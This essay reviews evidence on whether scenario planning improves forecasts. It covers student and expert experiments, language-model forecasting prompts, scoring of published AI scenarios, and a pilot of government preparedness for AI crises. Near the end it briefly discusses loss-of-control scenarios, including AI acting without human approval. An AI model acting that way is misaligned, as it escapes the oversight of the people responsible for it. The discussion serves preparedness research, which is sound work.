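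Demand for one phone, Product K, had averaged 122 units but fell to 99 in the last week. The optimistic scenario praised the phone's features, while the pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part. The fall was only noise, but a student who had just seen it could easily blame the dispute and expect a further decline. The researchers' statistical model implies a forecast of about 99 without scenarios and about 92 with them. Students who read the scenarios nevertheless rated them about 4.3 out of 5 for usefulness in constructing forecasts.

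The experiment was a harsh test because any reaction to the stories counted as an error. Demand averaged 125 whether or not the supplier was in dispute. In a real company, the dispute might well have affected sales. AI scenarios also make causal claims that may be true, and no important AI trend just fluctuates around a fixed level the way demand did in the experiment.

Readers of a scenario set may still choose the story that fits the latest news. They may take the fast scenario as confirmed after an impressive new model, or switch to the slow scenario after a disappointing one. A team could ask readers to explain how the latest result might have come about in *each* scenario before forecasting. It could also put numbers in its storylines. Goodwin and colleagues found no significant difference between the mild and strong stories, so readers may not interpret "somewhat lower" and "significantly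 lower" as different quantities.

### Experts and thirty-year investments

Officials planning for AI have more in common with the experts Phadnis and colleagues studied than with students forecasting next week's phone sales. In three workshops at American transport agencies, executives, planners and other specialists judged investments such as highways, rail lines and ports over a 30-year horizon. The first two workshops measured changes in judgement and confidence. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, with a similar mix of organisations in each group. The experts gave recommendations before seeing any scenario, after working on one, and after all the groups had compared their conclusions.

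The experts changed 55% of their judgements in the first workshop and 69% in the second, counting changes in either the recommendation or their confidence in it. But their average confidence hardly changed. In the second workshop it was 81.1% before the exercise and 81.4% after. Many individual changes cancelled out, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have concluded that the exercise had no effect.

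The experts also came to favour investments that suited their own scenario. In the second workshop, when experts changed their judgement of an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgements. When they changed their judgement of an investment that their group had found wasteful, they became less favourable 69% of the time, compared with 53% overall. Experts who were certain at the start changed their minds about half as often as the rest. An official who studies only the fast-progress scenario may therefore come to prefer plans suited to fast progress, without any new evidence that fast progress is likely.

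The same experts decided which investments were useful and then gave the final judgements, which weakens this evidence. If a persuasive port manager won over his group for reasons unrelated to its scenario, both measures would have gone up. There was also no control group of experts who answered the questions twice without a workshop, so some of the changes may just be the ordinary inconsistency of people repeating a questionnaire.

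In the third workshop, 27 experts chose investment strategies for 13 kinds of infrastructure. The share of choices for the least flexible strategy, which committed money to specific projects, fell from 65% before the scenarios to 50% afterwards. The share for the two most flexible strategies rose from 20% to 34%. Keeping options open is often sensible when planners can't tell which future will arrive, though money held back for later can't relieve a congested port now. The discussion had also drawn attention to which investments worked in every scenario, and this may have suggested to participants what the organisers hoped to hear.

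These results give a ministry some reason to expect that an AI scenario workshop would change what its officials recommend. They don't show whether the new recommendations would be better, and the transport experts' choices can't be judged until the 2040s. Other evidence on decision quality is no stronger. Phadnis and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Meissner and Wulf in which scenario planning made students less sensitive to how a choice was framed and led them to rate their own decisions as better. The same paper also cites a 2001 study that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but that may be because successful firms have more time and money for scenario planning.

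### Why a detailed story seems likely

One reason to doubt that scenarios improve forecasts is that a story can make an outcome seem more likely by adding causes to it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that fewer than 35% of UK firms will use AI in December 2030. She then reads a scenario in which courts make firms liable for AI's mistakes, insurers refuse to cover them, and fewer than 35% of firms use AI as a result. She can picture this, so she gives the scenario a 15% chance. But the scenario is only one way adoption could stay below 35%, so it can't be more likely than the outcome itself. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

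The official would get a lower figure if she estimated the probability of each step. If she gives the court rulings a 30% chance, the insurers' refusal a 40% chance given those rulings, and low adoption a 50% chance given both, the whole story has a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%. An author who lists many steps and slightly underestimates each one will end up with a figure that is far too low, but working through the steps still lets the official see what the story requires.

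Schoemaker thinks scenario planning may benefit from this fallacy because it can counteract overconfidence. An overconfident forecaster gives too little probability to extreme outcomes, and a vivid story about one of them makes her give it more. Suppose 10% is a reasonable estimate for an extreme outcome. If the story moves her from 2% to 8%, her estimate improves, but if the same story moves a colleague from 10% to 30%, his gets much worse. The two biases cancel out only when they are similar in size. Researchers can check whether they are for forecasts of next year's profit margins, but hardly for forecasts of events decades away.

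A related problem is the *unpacking effect*. When people judge the specific cases of an outcome one at a time, the probabilities they give add up to more than the probability they give the outcome as a whole. For example, an official might give rapid AI progress a 20% chance. Asked separately about rapid progress through automated research, through a new training method and through any other route, she might say 12%, 10% and 8%, which add up to 30%. Each question brings new reasons to mind, and she never has to lower one estimate to raise another.

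The same can happen with a whole scenario set. Suppose a set has four scenarios, exactly one of which must occur, and she judges them one at a time:

| Scenario | Judged separately | After subtracting 7.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 25% | 17.5% |
| Slow progress | 35% | 27.5% |
| Steady progress | 40% | 32.5% |
| Rapid progress | 30% | 22.5% |
| Total | 130% | 100% |

The simplest remedy is to make the probabilities add up to 100%. The political scientist Philip Tetlock did this in his long study of expert predictions, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Collins, the experts rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, and the ratings had to total 10, so an expert who raised one rating had to lower another. The book also has a chapter on how scenario exercises inflate probabilities.

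If forecasters have already given too much, subtracting the same amount from each figure will improve their Brier score whichever scenario occurs. Let n be the number of scenarios and let the probabilities add up to 1 + nd, so that d is the amount to subtract from each. The score then falls by

2d × nd − nd² = nd²

In the table, n is 4 and d is 0.075, so the official's score improves by 4 × 0.075², or 0.0225. The result holds as long as no probability drops below zero and exactly one of the scenarios occurs. If the scenarios don't cover every possible outcome, she needs to add an option such as "none of these".

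Adjusting probabilities to add up to 100% doesn't remove the advantage of a well-written story. Suppose a forecaster gives slow, moderate and rapid progress 45%, 40% and 15%. She then reads ten pages about the rapid scenario and a paragraph about each of the others, and raises rapid progress to 35%. Her probabilities now total 120%. Subtracting 6.7 points from each leaves rapid progress at about 28%, nearly double her original estimate, although the extra pages may have contained no evidence. A team can reduce this effect by asking for probabilities before handing out the stories, giving each scenario similar space, and asking people who change their minds which new fact persuaded them.

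### Scenario prompts for language models

Testing prompts on language models is far cheaper than running workshops, and researchers can ask the same question with and without scenarios. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* tests 38 short prompts on four models, then 18 longer ones on six. The models, all released in 2024, answered 100 yes-or-no questions on topics such as conflict, economics and the weather. All the questions had answers by the end of that year. Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better, and the models averaged about 0.21.

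One of the short prompts told the model to analyse hypothetical scenarios before answering. Four of the longer prompts combined this with other instructions. The table shows how each of these prompts changed the Brier score compared with only asking for a probability. A negative change means greater accuracy.

| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Analyse hypothetical scenarios | −0.007 |
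| The same, and explain an imagined success and an imagined failure | +0.004 |
| The same as the first, with a "step-back" instruction | −0.001 |
| Scenarios, imagined success and failure, past frequencies, and pros and cons | −0.009 |
| All nine short instructions that had seemed to help, including scenarios | −0.006 |

None of these changes was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of prompts they had tried. The first was an improvement of about 3%, with a margin of error from roughly a 0.017 improvement to a 0.003 deterioration, so a modest benefit is still possible. The model's answers were also slightly further from 50% with the scenario prompt than without it, so asking it to imagine both outcomes didn't make its answers more cautious. Some other prompts clearly worsened the score, including one telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning, which worsened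 it by 0.030.

A full story can be worse than a brief instruction to consider scenarios. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 464 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, along with relevant news articles. The models either forecast directly or wrote a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which two famous forecasters discuss the question. On the main set of 334 questions, 11 of the 12 models were less accurate with the script, although earlier work had suggested that fiction could draw out knowledge a model doesn't show when asked directly. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3, the best model at direct forecasting, rose from 0.135 to 0.199 (lower is better). On the other 130 questions, ten of the 12 models did worse with the script.

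Lu prompted the model to write one story in which the experts are never wrong. A scenario set contains contrasting stories, so it wouldn't require the model to treat one outcome as settled. Lu's result still supports asking for probabilities separately from the story, as in the procedure for office work, because a model that has just written a convincing story may keep its forecast consistent with it.

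Varied prompts don't guarantee varied forecasts. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 2,368 descriptions of economic experts and asked it to complete 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters. The resulting forecasts were not measurably more accurate than 100 forecasts made without the descriptions. They also varied far less than the real experts' forecasts. For inflation in the following year, their standard deviation was typically 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for the human panel.

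A panel of experts can agree on 2% and still consider 4% quite possible, so disagreement among experts isn't the same as uncertainty. A team that simulates a thousand experts and uses their lowest and highest forecasts as its low and high statements could therefore end up with a very narrow range. It would do better to ask directly for percentiles or surprising outcomes, then compare the answers with past forecasting errors.

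None of these tests involved forecasts decades ahead. Lu's questions took 38 days on average to resolve, and some in the prompt study took only a week. Over such short periods, past frequencies and recent news often provide most of the useful information, so scenarios add little. Scenarios might help more with questions about 2045, for which past frequencies are a poor guide, but their errors would also have much longer to grow.

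### Being told the true scenario

Scenarios improve forecasts when somebody supplies the right one. *What If TSF* (Jang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 114 cases from three data series: natural gas prices, the value of the US dollar, and support for political parties in polls. In each case, five AI systems saw 24 past values and predicted the next 20, then repeated the forecast with a short text about conditions that actually occurred during the forecast period, such as a change in supply. The text did not include the values they had to predict.

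The true scenario reduced the mean squared error of every system by between 7% and 15%, which makes the typical error only about 4% to 8% smaller. Even though it gave correct information about the future, it helped in only 56% to 67% of cases, depending on the system. The researchers had chosen periods in which forecasts based only on past values were persistently wrong. Outside information should be most useful in such periods, so the gain might be smaller in ordinary ones.

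Jang and colleagues also gave the systems invented scenarios to test whether they responded sensibly. The systems moved their forecasts in the expected direction 72% to 90% of the time, but they made a larger change for a stronger version of the same scenario only 54% to 77% of the time. Goodwin's students had shown a similar weakness. Irrelevant information left the forecasts almost unchanged, as it should, in only 66% to 85% of cases.

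Unlike these systems, a team writing scenarios for 2040 doesn't know which of its stories is true. Suppose that 35% of firms will use AI in a slow world and 75% in a fast one, and that the two worlds are equally likely. The forecast that minimises the expected squared error is 55%, which will be 20 points off in either world. The team could eliminate that error if it learned which world will occur, but it still won't know this after writing a detailed story about each, so its best forecast will still be 55%.

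Writing scenarios improves a forecast only if it corrects a mistake. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be 35%, in a slow world, or 75%, in a fast one. If a forecaster ignores the fast world and forecasts 40%, her squared error is 25 in the slow world and 1,225 in the fast one, an average of 625. Thinking through the fast world could lead her to forecast 55%, which lowers the average to 400. But scenarios can also make her forecast worse. If she picks her favourite and forecasts 35% or 75%, she will be exactly right half the time and 40 points off the other half, for an average of 800.

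In general, the uncertainty in a forecast has two parts:

total variance = average variance within the scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

Learning which scenario is true removes the second part. Writing several possible scenarios doesn't remove either part, but it may help the forecaster estimate both more accurately. The second part can also be small, as it was for the economists' growth forecasts in Karger and colleagues' survey.

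### A test on AI questions

None of these experiments compared forecasts about AI made with and without a carefully built scenario set. Polyscene's retrospective test compared the program's stories with later events, but nobody used the stories to make forecasts. A forecasting group could run a direct test by randomly dividing its members into three groups. The first would forecast straight away, the second would read a scenario set first, and the third would first read an equally long briefing with the same facts but no stories. The third group is needed to tell whether any benefit came from the scenarios or just from the extra information and time.

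Every participant would give 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for perhaps 20 quantities one or two years ahead, such as benchmark scores, prices and the share of firms using AI. The researchers could then score the medians for accuracy and check how often the outcomes fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles. They could also give each participant a fixed imaginary budget to divide among several policies, and later calculate which choices would have worked well.

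The test would need more people than Goodwin and colleagues had. In their experiment, scenarios raised the average error by about 7 units, and individual students' average errors had a standard deviation of about 8. Researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as that 7-unit increase.

Such a test would take two years and still wouldn't measure accuracy over decades. But the same people could give ranges for 2040 and probabilities for a few long-term scenarios, judged one at a time. If the scenario readers' short-term ranges became wider and contained more of the outcomes, their wider ranges for 2040 would be easier to trust. If their long-term probabilities added up to 130%, the researchers would know straight away that the stories had inflated some of them.

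## How published AI scenarios have compared with events

Nobody has yet run that controlled test, but some published AI scenarios are now old enough to compare with events. Most of them describe 2030, so a check in October 2026 can cover only their interim claims, such as events set in 2025, figures for particular years, and low predictions of AI capability that systems have already exceeded.

### Scoring a scenario set

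A scenario set's *coverage* is the share of drivers for which the actual outcome falls between the lowest and highest values in the set. Authors can raise coverage just by widening every range, so scorers should always report the width of the ranges too.

The *interval score* combines the two, and lower scores are better. For an 80% range, it is

width of the range + 10 × the distance by which the outcome falls outside it

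Suppose three forecasters give 80% ranges for the share of UK firms that will use AI in 2030.

| Range | Score if the share is 60% | Score if the share is 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% to 65% | 10 | 110 |
| 40% to 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 0% to 100% | 100 | 100 |

The last forecaster's range gives a ministry no information because it includes every possible outcome, yet she would rank first of the three on coverage alone. She scores 100 whatever happens, and the second forecaster beats her unless the share turns out to be below 34% or above 86%.

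The multiplier of 10 encourages forecasters to report their uncertainty honestly. If the second forecaster raises the top of his range by one point, he adds one point for width but avoids ten points of penalty whenever the share ends up above the new limit. The change improves his expected score if he thinks the chance of that is more than 10%, so he does best by putting the top of the range at his 90th percentile and the bottom at his 10th. For other ranges, the multiplier is 2 divided by the fraction of outcomes that should fall outside, which makes it 4 for a 50% range.

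Scenario authors rarely say which percentiles their extremes represent. A scorer can treat the extremes as an 80% range to compare several sets, but has to say so. The drivers are also related, so if AI improves much faster than anyone expected, capability, adoption and displacement may all fall outside their ranges. A scorer who recorded three misses would then be counting one mistake three times. Probabilities need a separate score, such as the Brier score, but neither the British sets nor the Centre for Future Generations' set includes probabilities.

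### The 2023 scenarios from GO-Science

In its 2023 scenario set, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) scored five drivers from 1 to 5. Its low-end description of AI capability in 2030 was of gradual improvement, with systems limited to "call and response" under human oversight. By June 2026, GO-Science reported that AI systems had become agents that plan and carry out longer tasks with little human help. The low-end description was therefore out of date more than four years before its target date.

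The outcome in 2030 may well lie between the low and high statements, because the high one described an early form of AGI that can set its own goals, improve itself and act in the physical world. But AI systems are unlikely to lose abilities they already have, so the low statement no longer describes a plausible future. The scenario "AI Disappoints" has the same problem, because in it AI systems still struggle with complex reasoning in 2030 and only a few organisations use semi-autonomous agents.

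The 2026 edition has an annex that compares the two sets of scenarios. The office lowered the capability score from 3 to 1 when it turned "AI 'Wild West'" into "Open Frontier", even though the AI systems in the new version are far stronger. They write nearly all code and outperform experts in cybersecurity, while those in the old version had improved only moderately, mainly at generating content. The score fell because the office now considers the new version's level of capability a slowdown. Comparisons between the two sets should therefore use the written descriptions rather than the scores. Some of the other changes were editorial, such as the merging of two similar scenarios, so the annex is better evidence of how the office's thinking changed than of what happened.

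No scenario in the 2023 set scored above 3 on the global cooperation driver. That range could easily have been wrong, but it has held up so far. The office describes cooperation on AI governance in 2026 as increasingly fragmented. On the access driver, all five scenarios scored either 1 or 5, but 2026 has features of both extremes. A few companies dominate the most advanced development, while open-weight models are only about three months behind. The range of scores in the 2023 set included this outcome, but no scenario resembled it.

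GO-Science also listed 15 "key turning points in 2025" that would lead to its five scenarios. The turning points are easier to check, and the 2026 edition contains evidence on several of them.

| Turning point in 2025 | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict disrupts supplies from a major chip maker | Unpredictable Advanced AI | The office reports no such disruption |
| A shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow AI systems | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Developers planned enormous data centres, and general-purpose systems still lead |
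| Cheap, capable AI products from authoritarian states find users worldwide | AI "Wild West" | Chinese companies became the leaders in open-weight models |
| A major breakthrough in AI architecture calms fears that scaling has reached its limit | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Partly: training in step-by-step reasoning brought large gains, but the underlying architecture stayed the same |
| Competition between developers leads to rapid progress | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Yes |
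| An "AI bust" causes a brief financial crisis | AI Disappoints | No: outside funding for AI companies rose by over 200% |

Of the 15 scenarios, two clearly happened, about two partly happened and at least four did not. The rest, such as one in which hostile groups follow open-source research closely, are too vague to judge or need other evidence.

A low success rate is normal for a set of contrasting scenarios, since an AI boom and an AI bust can't both happen in the same year. The turning points are a more useful test, but they didn't show very well which scenario was approaching, because the two that clearly happened belong to scenarios with quite different problems. In one, the police struggle with a large volume of AI-enabled crime, and in the other, a single company controls a system that nobody can fully test.

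The 2026 edition also postpones the bust, with a market correction in 2028 in both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier". That may prove right, but if every new edition postpones the same event by three years, nobody will ever be able to show that the prediction was wrong. Authors could avoid this by publishing a list of the previous edition's dated events and stating which ones did not happen.

### The new low statement and the mathematics results

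Recent results may already contradict the office's new low statement on capability too, which describes AI systems in 2030 that support scientific discoveries but cannot make breakthroughs on their own. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

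To contradict the low statement, a result has to be correct, important and largely the AI system's own work. Lean can largely settle whether a result is correct, though mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal version states the theorem they care about. OpenAI accepts that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's report on the release. Specialists need time to decide which results are important. It is harder to tell from finished papers whether the model worked autonomously, because they don't show who chose the problems, how many attempts failed or how much people helped.

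If even one important result meets all three conditions, that part of the low statement is already false and will almost certainly be false in 2030. The other parts could still come true.

The office could correct the statement by limiting it to fields where a computer can't check the answer. Its own evidence supports this distinction. The office warns that progress in mathematics and coding may not carry over to tasks such as forming hypotheses. It also lists mathematics among the fields where AI far outperforms experts in its middle trajectory, "Trajectory 2", but not in the corresponding list for the slow trajectory. If the new results hold up, they would fit the middle trajectory better.

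Software raises a similar doubt. In the slow trajectory, AI systems in 2030 complete software tasks that would take an experienced person days. The office reports that AI systems could already complete 12-hour tasks about half of the time in February 2026, and that the length of task they can complete at that rate has been doubling roughly every seven months. Since progress slows only after 2028 in both of the office's low-capability scenarios, the length would have doubled almost five times by the end of that year, to about 350 hours, or two months of full-time work. The office places tasks of "a month or longer" in the *middle* trajectory.

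The slow trajectory is still possible, but on this measure the slowdown would have to start well before the date in the storylines. The measure covers mainly software tasks with clear goals, and the office cautions against extrapolating from a single benchmark. The office could also keep the scenario and move the slowdown to 2027.

### Projections that share a starting point

The Centre for Future Generations gave yearly figures for its scenarios, which should make them easier to test. One figure is the number of operations in each year's largest training run, whether or not the developer releases the model. The centre started from 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 2024, an estimate for xAI's Grok 3, and multiplied this by a different growth factor for each scenario.

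| Scenario | Growth factor | Implied largest run in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | 2.5 | 1.15 × 10²⁷ |
| Big AI | 3 | 1.38 × 10²⁷ |
| Diplomacy and Arms Race | 3.25 | 1.50 × 10²⁷ |
| Take-Off | 3.5 | 1.61 × 10²⁷ |

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If this was the largest run of 2025, the true growth factor was about 1.1, and every scenario was too high by a factor of 2.3 to 3.2. Outsiders have to estimate these figures from clues such as the number of chips, and another developer may have completed a larger run without announcing it. That run would have to be more than twice as large as Grok 4's for even the lowest projection to be correct.

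The five scenarios could all be wrong together because their highest figure for 2025 is only 1.4 times the lowest, and all five depend on the same estimate for Grok 3. If that estimate was twice the true number, all five projections would be twice as high as the centre intended. The centre also counted Grok 3 as a 2024 model, although xAI released it in February 2025. Counting it as a 2025 model would delay the whole series by a year.

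The projections diverge later because the centre assumed that growth would slow at different rates. It gives a rate of 0.7 for "The Plateau" and 0.9 for "Take-Off". If each year's growth factor is the previous one multiplied by this rate, the largest run in 2030 would take about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in "The Plateau" and 1.7 × 10²⁹ in "Take-Off", before any adjustments for events in the storylines. The second figure is over 300 times the first and exceeds the 10²⁹ operations that the centre cites as an upper bound for 2030.

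The set's range is very narrow for its first year and very wide for 2030. A forecaster's range also widens with time, but it should start wide enough to include errors in the current data. The centre could have used low and high estimates for 2024 and let at least one scenario start with almost no growth.

Slower growth in training runs doesn't mean that "The Plateau" was right about 2025. According to the Government Office for Science, AI systems continued to improve quickly, and the largest recent gains came from further training after the main run. In the scenario, an economic downturn also makes investors cautious before 2027, but actual investment soared in 2025. The centre had warned that computation and capability need not rise together, which is a good reason to score them as separate drivers.

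The centre's other yearly figure is the best score on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks. All its scenarios start from the 2024 score of 0.75. The score rises by about 0.05 to 0.1 a year in the slow scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in the fast ones, which would put the range for 2025 at roughly 0.80 to 1.00. But the centre's 2025 estimate for "Take-Off" is 1.21, the same as the median forecast on Metaculus at the time. That is a rise of 0.46, about twice the yearly increase it describes for that scenario. Its notes on "The Plateau" give gains of "~0.5-1 units at best", probably with the decimal point in the wrong place, since gains that large would put the slowest scenario above the fastest.

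A scorer would first have to decide which of these numbers to use, and would then need a 2025 result from all seven tasks under the original conditions. The centre had already run into this problem by April 2025, when the available tests of newer models covered only some of the tasks and used tighter limits. One model seemed to do better than 0.75, but this may have been due to a very high score on a single task. All the projections also start from 0.75, so they would all be too low if that figure understated what AI systems could do in 2024, for instance because the testers gave them poor tools.

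RE-Bench will also become less useful as AI improves. The centre expects scores to level off at about 1.7, after which they can't be used to distinguish a fast scenario from a faster one. Authors who want to check their scenarios in 2030 should choose at least one measure without a ceiling, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

### One story and many forecasters

*AI 2027* describes a single storyline rather than a range of outcomes, so its authors have checked it by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the story. They first estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the story's pace, and later raised the estimate to closer to 75%.

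At 65% of the story's pace, developments that take one year in the story take about 18 months in reality, and at 75% they take 16 months. In the story, AI systems surpass all humans by the end of 2027, 32 months after publication. By simple proportion, this would happen in about May 2029 at the slower pace and November 2028 at the faster one.

This is a respectable result for such a detailed scenario, but it isn't strong evidence for its later predictions. The authors graded their own work and decided how much weight to give each prediction. Events so far have also tested only the early part, in which AI systems gradually improve. The most controversial part comes later, when AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. A forecast that assumes a constant pace of 75% would miss both such an acceleration and a plateau.

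Panels of forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts for the probability that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had reached the gold-medal standard. The squared error of a yes-or-no forecast is its Brier score, which was 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

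FRI's later review found a similar pattern in the tournament's questions on three other AI benchmarks, which makes the first surprise harder to attribute to bad luck. Across the four questions, superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. The results were therefore far out in the upper tails of the superforecasters' distributions.

AI systems have also passed some of the median forecasts in FRI's more recent surveys ahead of schedule. One was for METR's 80% time horizon, the length of the software tasks that an AI system can complete in 80% of attempts. FRI has concluded that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

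Half of all results should land above a panel's median, so one that does isn't a failure in itself. Even ten such results might amount to one surprise, because questions about AI benchmarks are closely related and a single year of fast progress could push all ten above the median. A scorer should therefore compare each result with the panel's 90th percentile. If the result is lower, the panel leaned towards slow progress but its range still included the result. If most results are higher, the ranges were also too narrow.

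Scoring a forecast before its target date can also make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose a panel's forecast for December 2026 has a median of 20 hours and a 90th percentile of 40 hours, and an AI system reaches 24 hours in May. That result is within the panel's range, but the best result may exceed 40 hours by December.

These records don't show whether storylines or panels forecast AI more accurately. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred and the panels predicted slower progress, but they answered different questions, and a story from 2025 had three more years of evidence than a survey from 2022. No published study seems to have scored scenario-based and ordinary forecasts on the same AI questions. FRI could do this with fairly little extra work by adding the measurable claims from a scenario set to its next survey, with the same deadlines.

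### Using scenarios to prepare for an AI crisis

The GO-Science scenarios are meant to help officials prepare, so they could be useful even if none of them comes true. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) describe a pilot of one way to prepare. They ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different AI crises, then look for abilities that would help in most of them.

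Britain's pandemic planning is an example of what can go wrong with a narrower approach. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government's plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the disease, as they did with COVID-19. In the United States, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios were about terrorism, which skewed the list of abilities planners thought the country needed.

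To avoid such a bias, Mengesha and colleagues chose four types of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each type they picked three yes-or-no drivers, such as whether someone intends the harm and whether the AI acts without human approval. This gives eight combinations per type and 32 in total. Their collection has 28 scenarios, so at least four combinations are empty. Where several scenarios fitted the same combination, they chose the most severe.

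They then listed 65 government capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target. For example, "contain" paired with "deployment" is the ability to stop people from using an AI system already in service. For each scenario, a rater first asks whether the capability is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.

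The ratings can be combined in different ways, depending on what a government wants:

| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No regret | It helps at least moderately, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | It helps at least moderately and costs only money and effort |
| No substitute | It helps at least moderately and nothing else could replace it |
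| Worst case | The same as "no substitute", but only in scenarios that threaten human survival |

Mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most of these rules, so a government could start on both before agreeing on how much risk to accept. The exception was the "decisive only" rule, because coordination rarely ends a crisis even though it is useful in almost all of them. Mobilising institutions met that rule in just 4% of scenarios, or about one of the 28, while containing deployment met it in 32%, or about nine.

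The raters also thought that a government would have to prepare most of the capabilities in advance. Existing institutions could improvise some of the response to a biological threat or a cyberattack, but much less of the response to a loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the team judged 12 of the 13 capabilities it rated to be indispensable. If that is right, a government that has ten of the 12 may be hardly better off than one that has none.

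The team also checked each of its scenarios against the five worlds in the office's 2026 set. Each scenario could occur in at least two of the worlds, though more scenarios suited "Take-Off" than "Slow Burn". This is a sensible way to use a broad scenario set, because a department can keep the five worlds as background and write its own crises for each without deciding which world is most likely.

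The results are very tentative. Team members did the ratings themselves, and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each. Mengesha and colleagues present the numbers as illustrations and say they were limited mainly by working hours, since the full table would require thousands of judgements. They also tried using language models as raters, but think someone must first check the models against experts.

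The method still involves some judgements about probability. Because every scenario has the same weight, a type of crisis with more scenarios has more influence on the result. If the team had written 20 scenarios about cyberattacks and three about biological threats, cyber capabilities would have risen in the ranking without any new evidence that cyberattacks were more likely. The team's preference for severe scenarios has a similar effect.

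The pilot shows that a small team can turn AI scenarios into a list of things for a government to do, but nobody used the list in a crisis or an exercise, so it's unknown whether such a list would improve a government's response. To test this directly, researchers could give two groups of officials the same budget and have only one group plan with the scenarios. Both groups would then face a simulated AI crisis that neither had seen, and independent judges could compare how quickly each found out what was happening, who took charge and whether they had the legal powers they needed.
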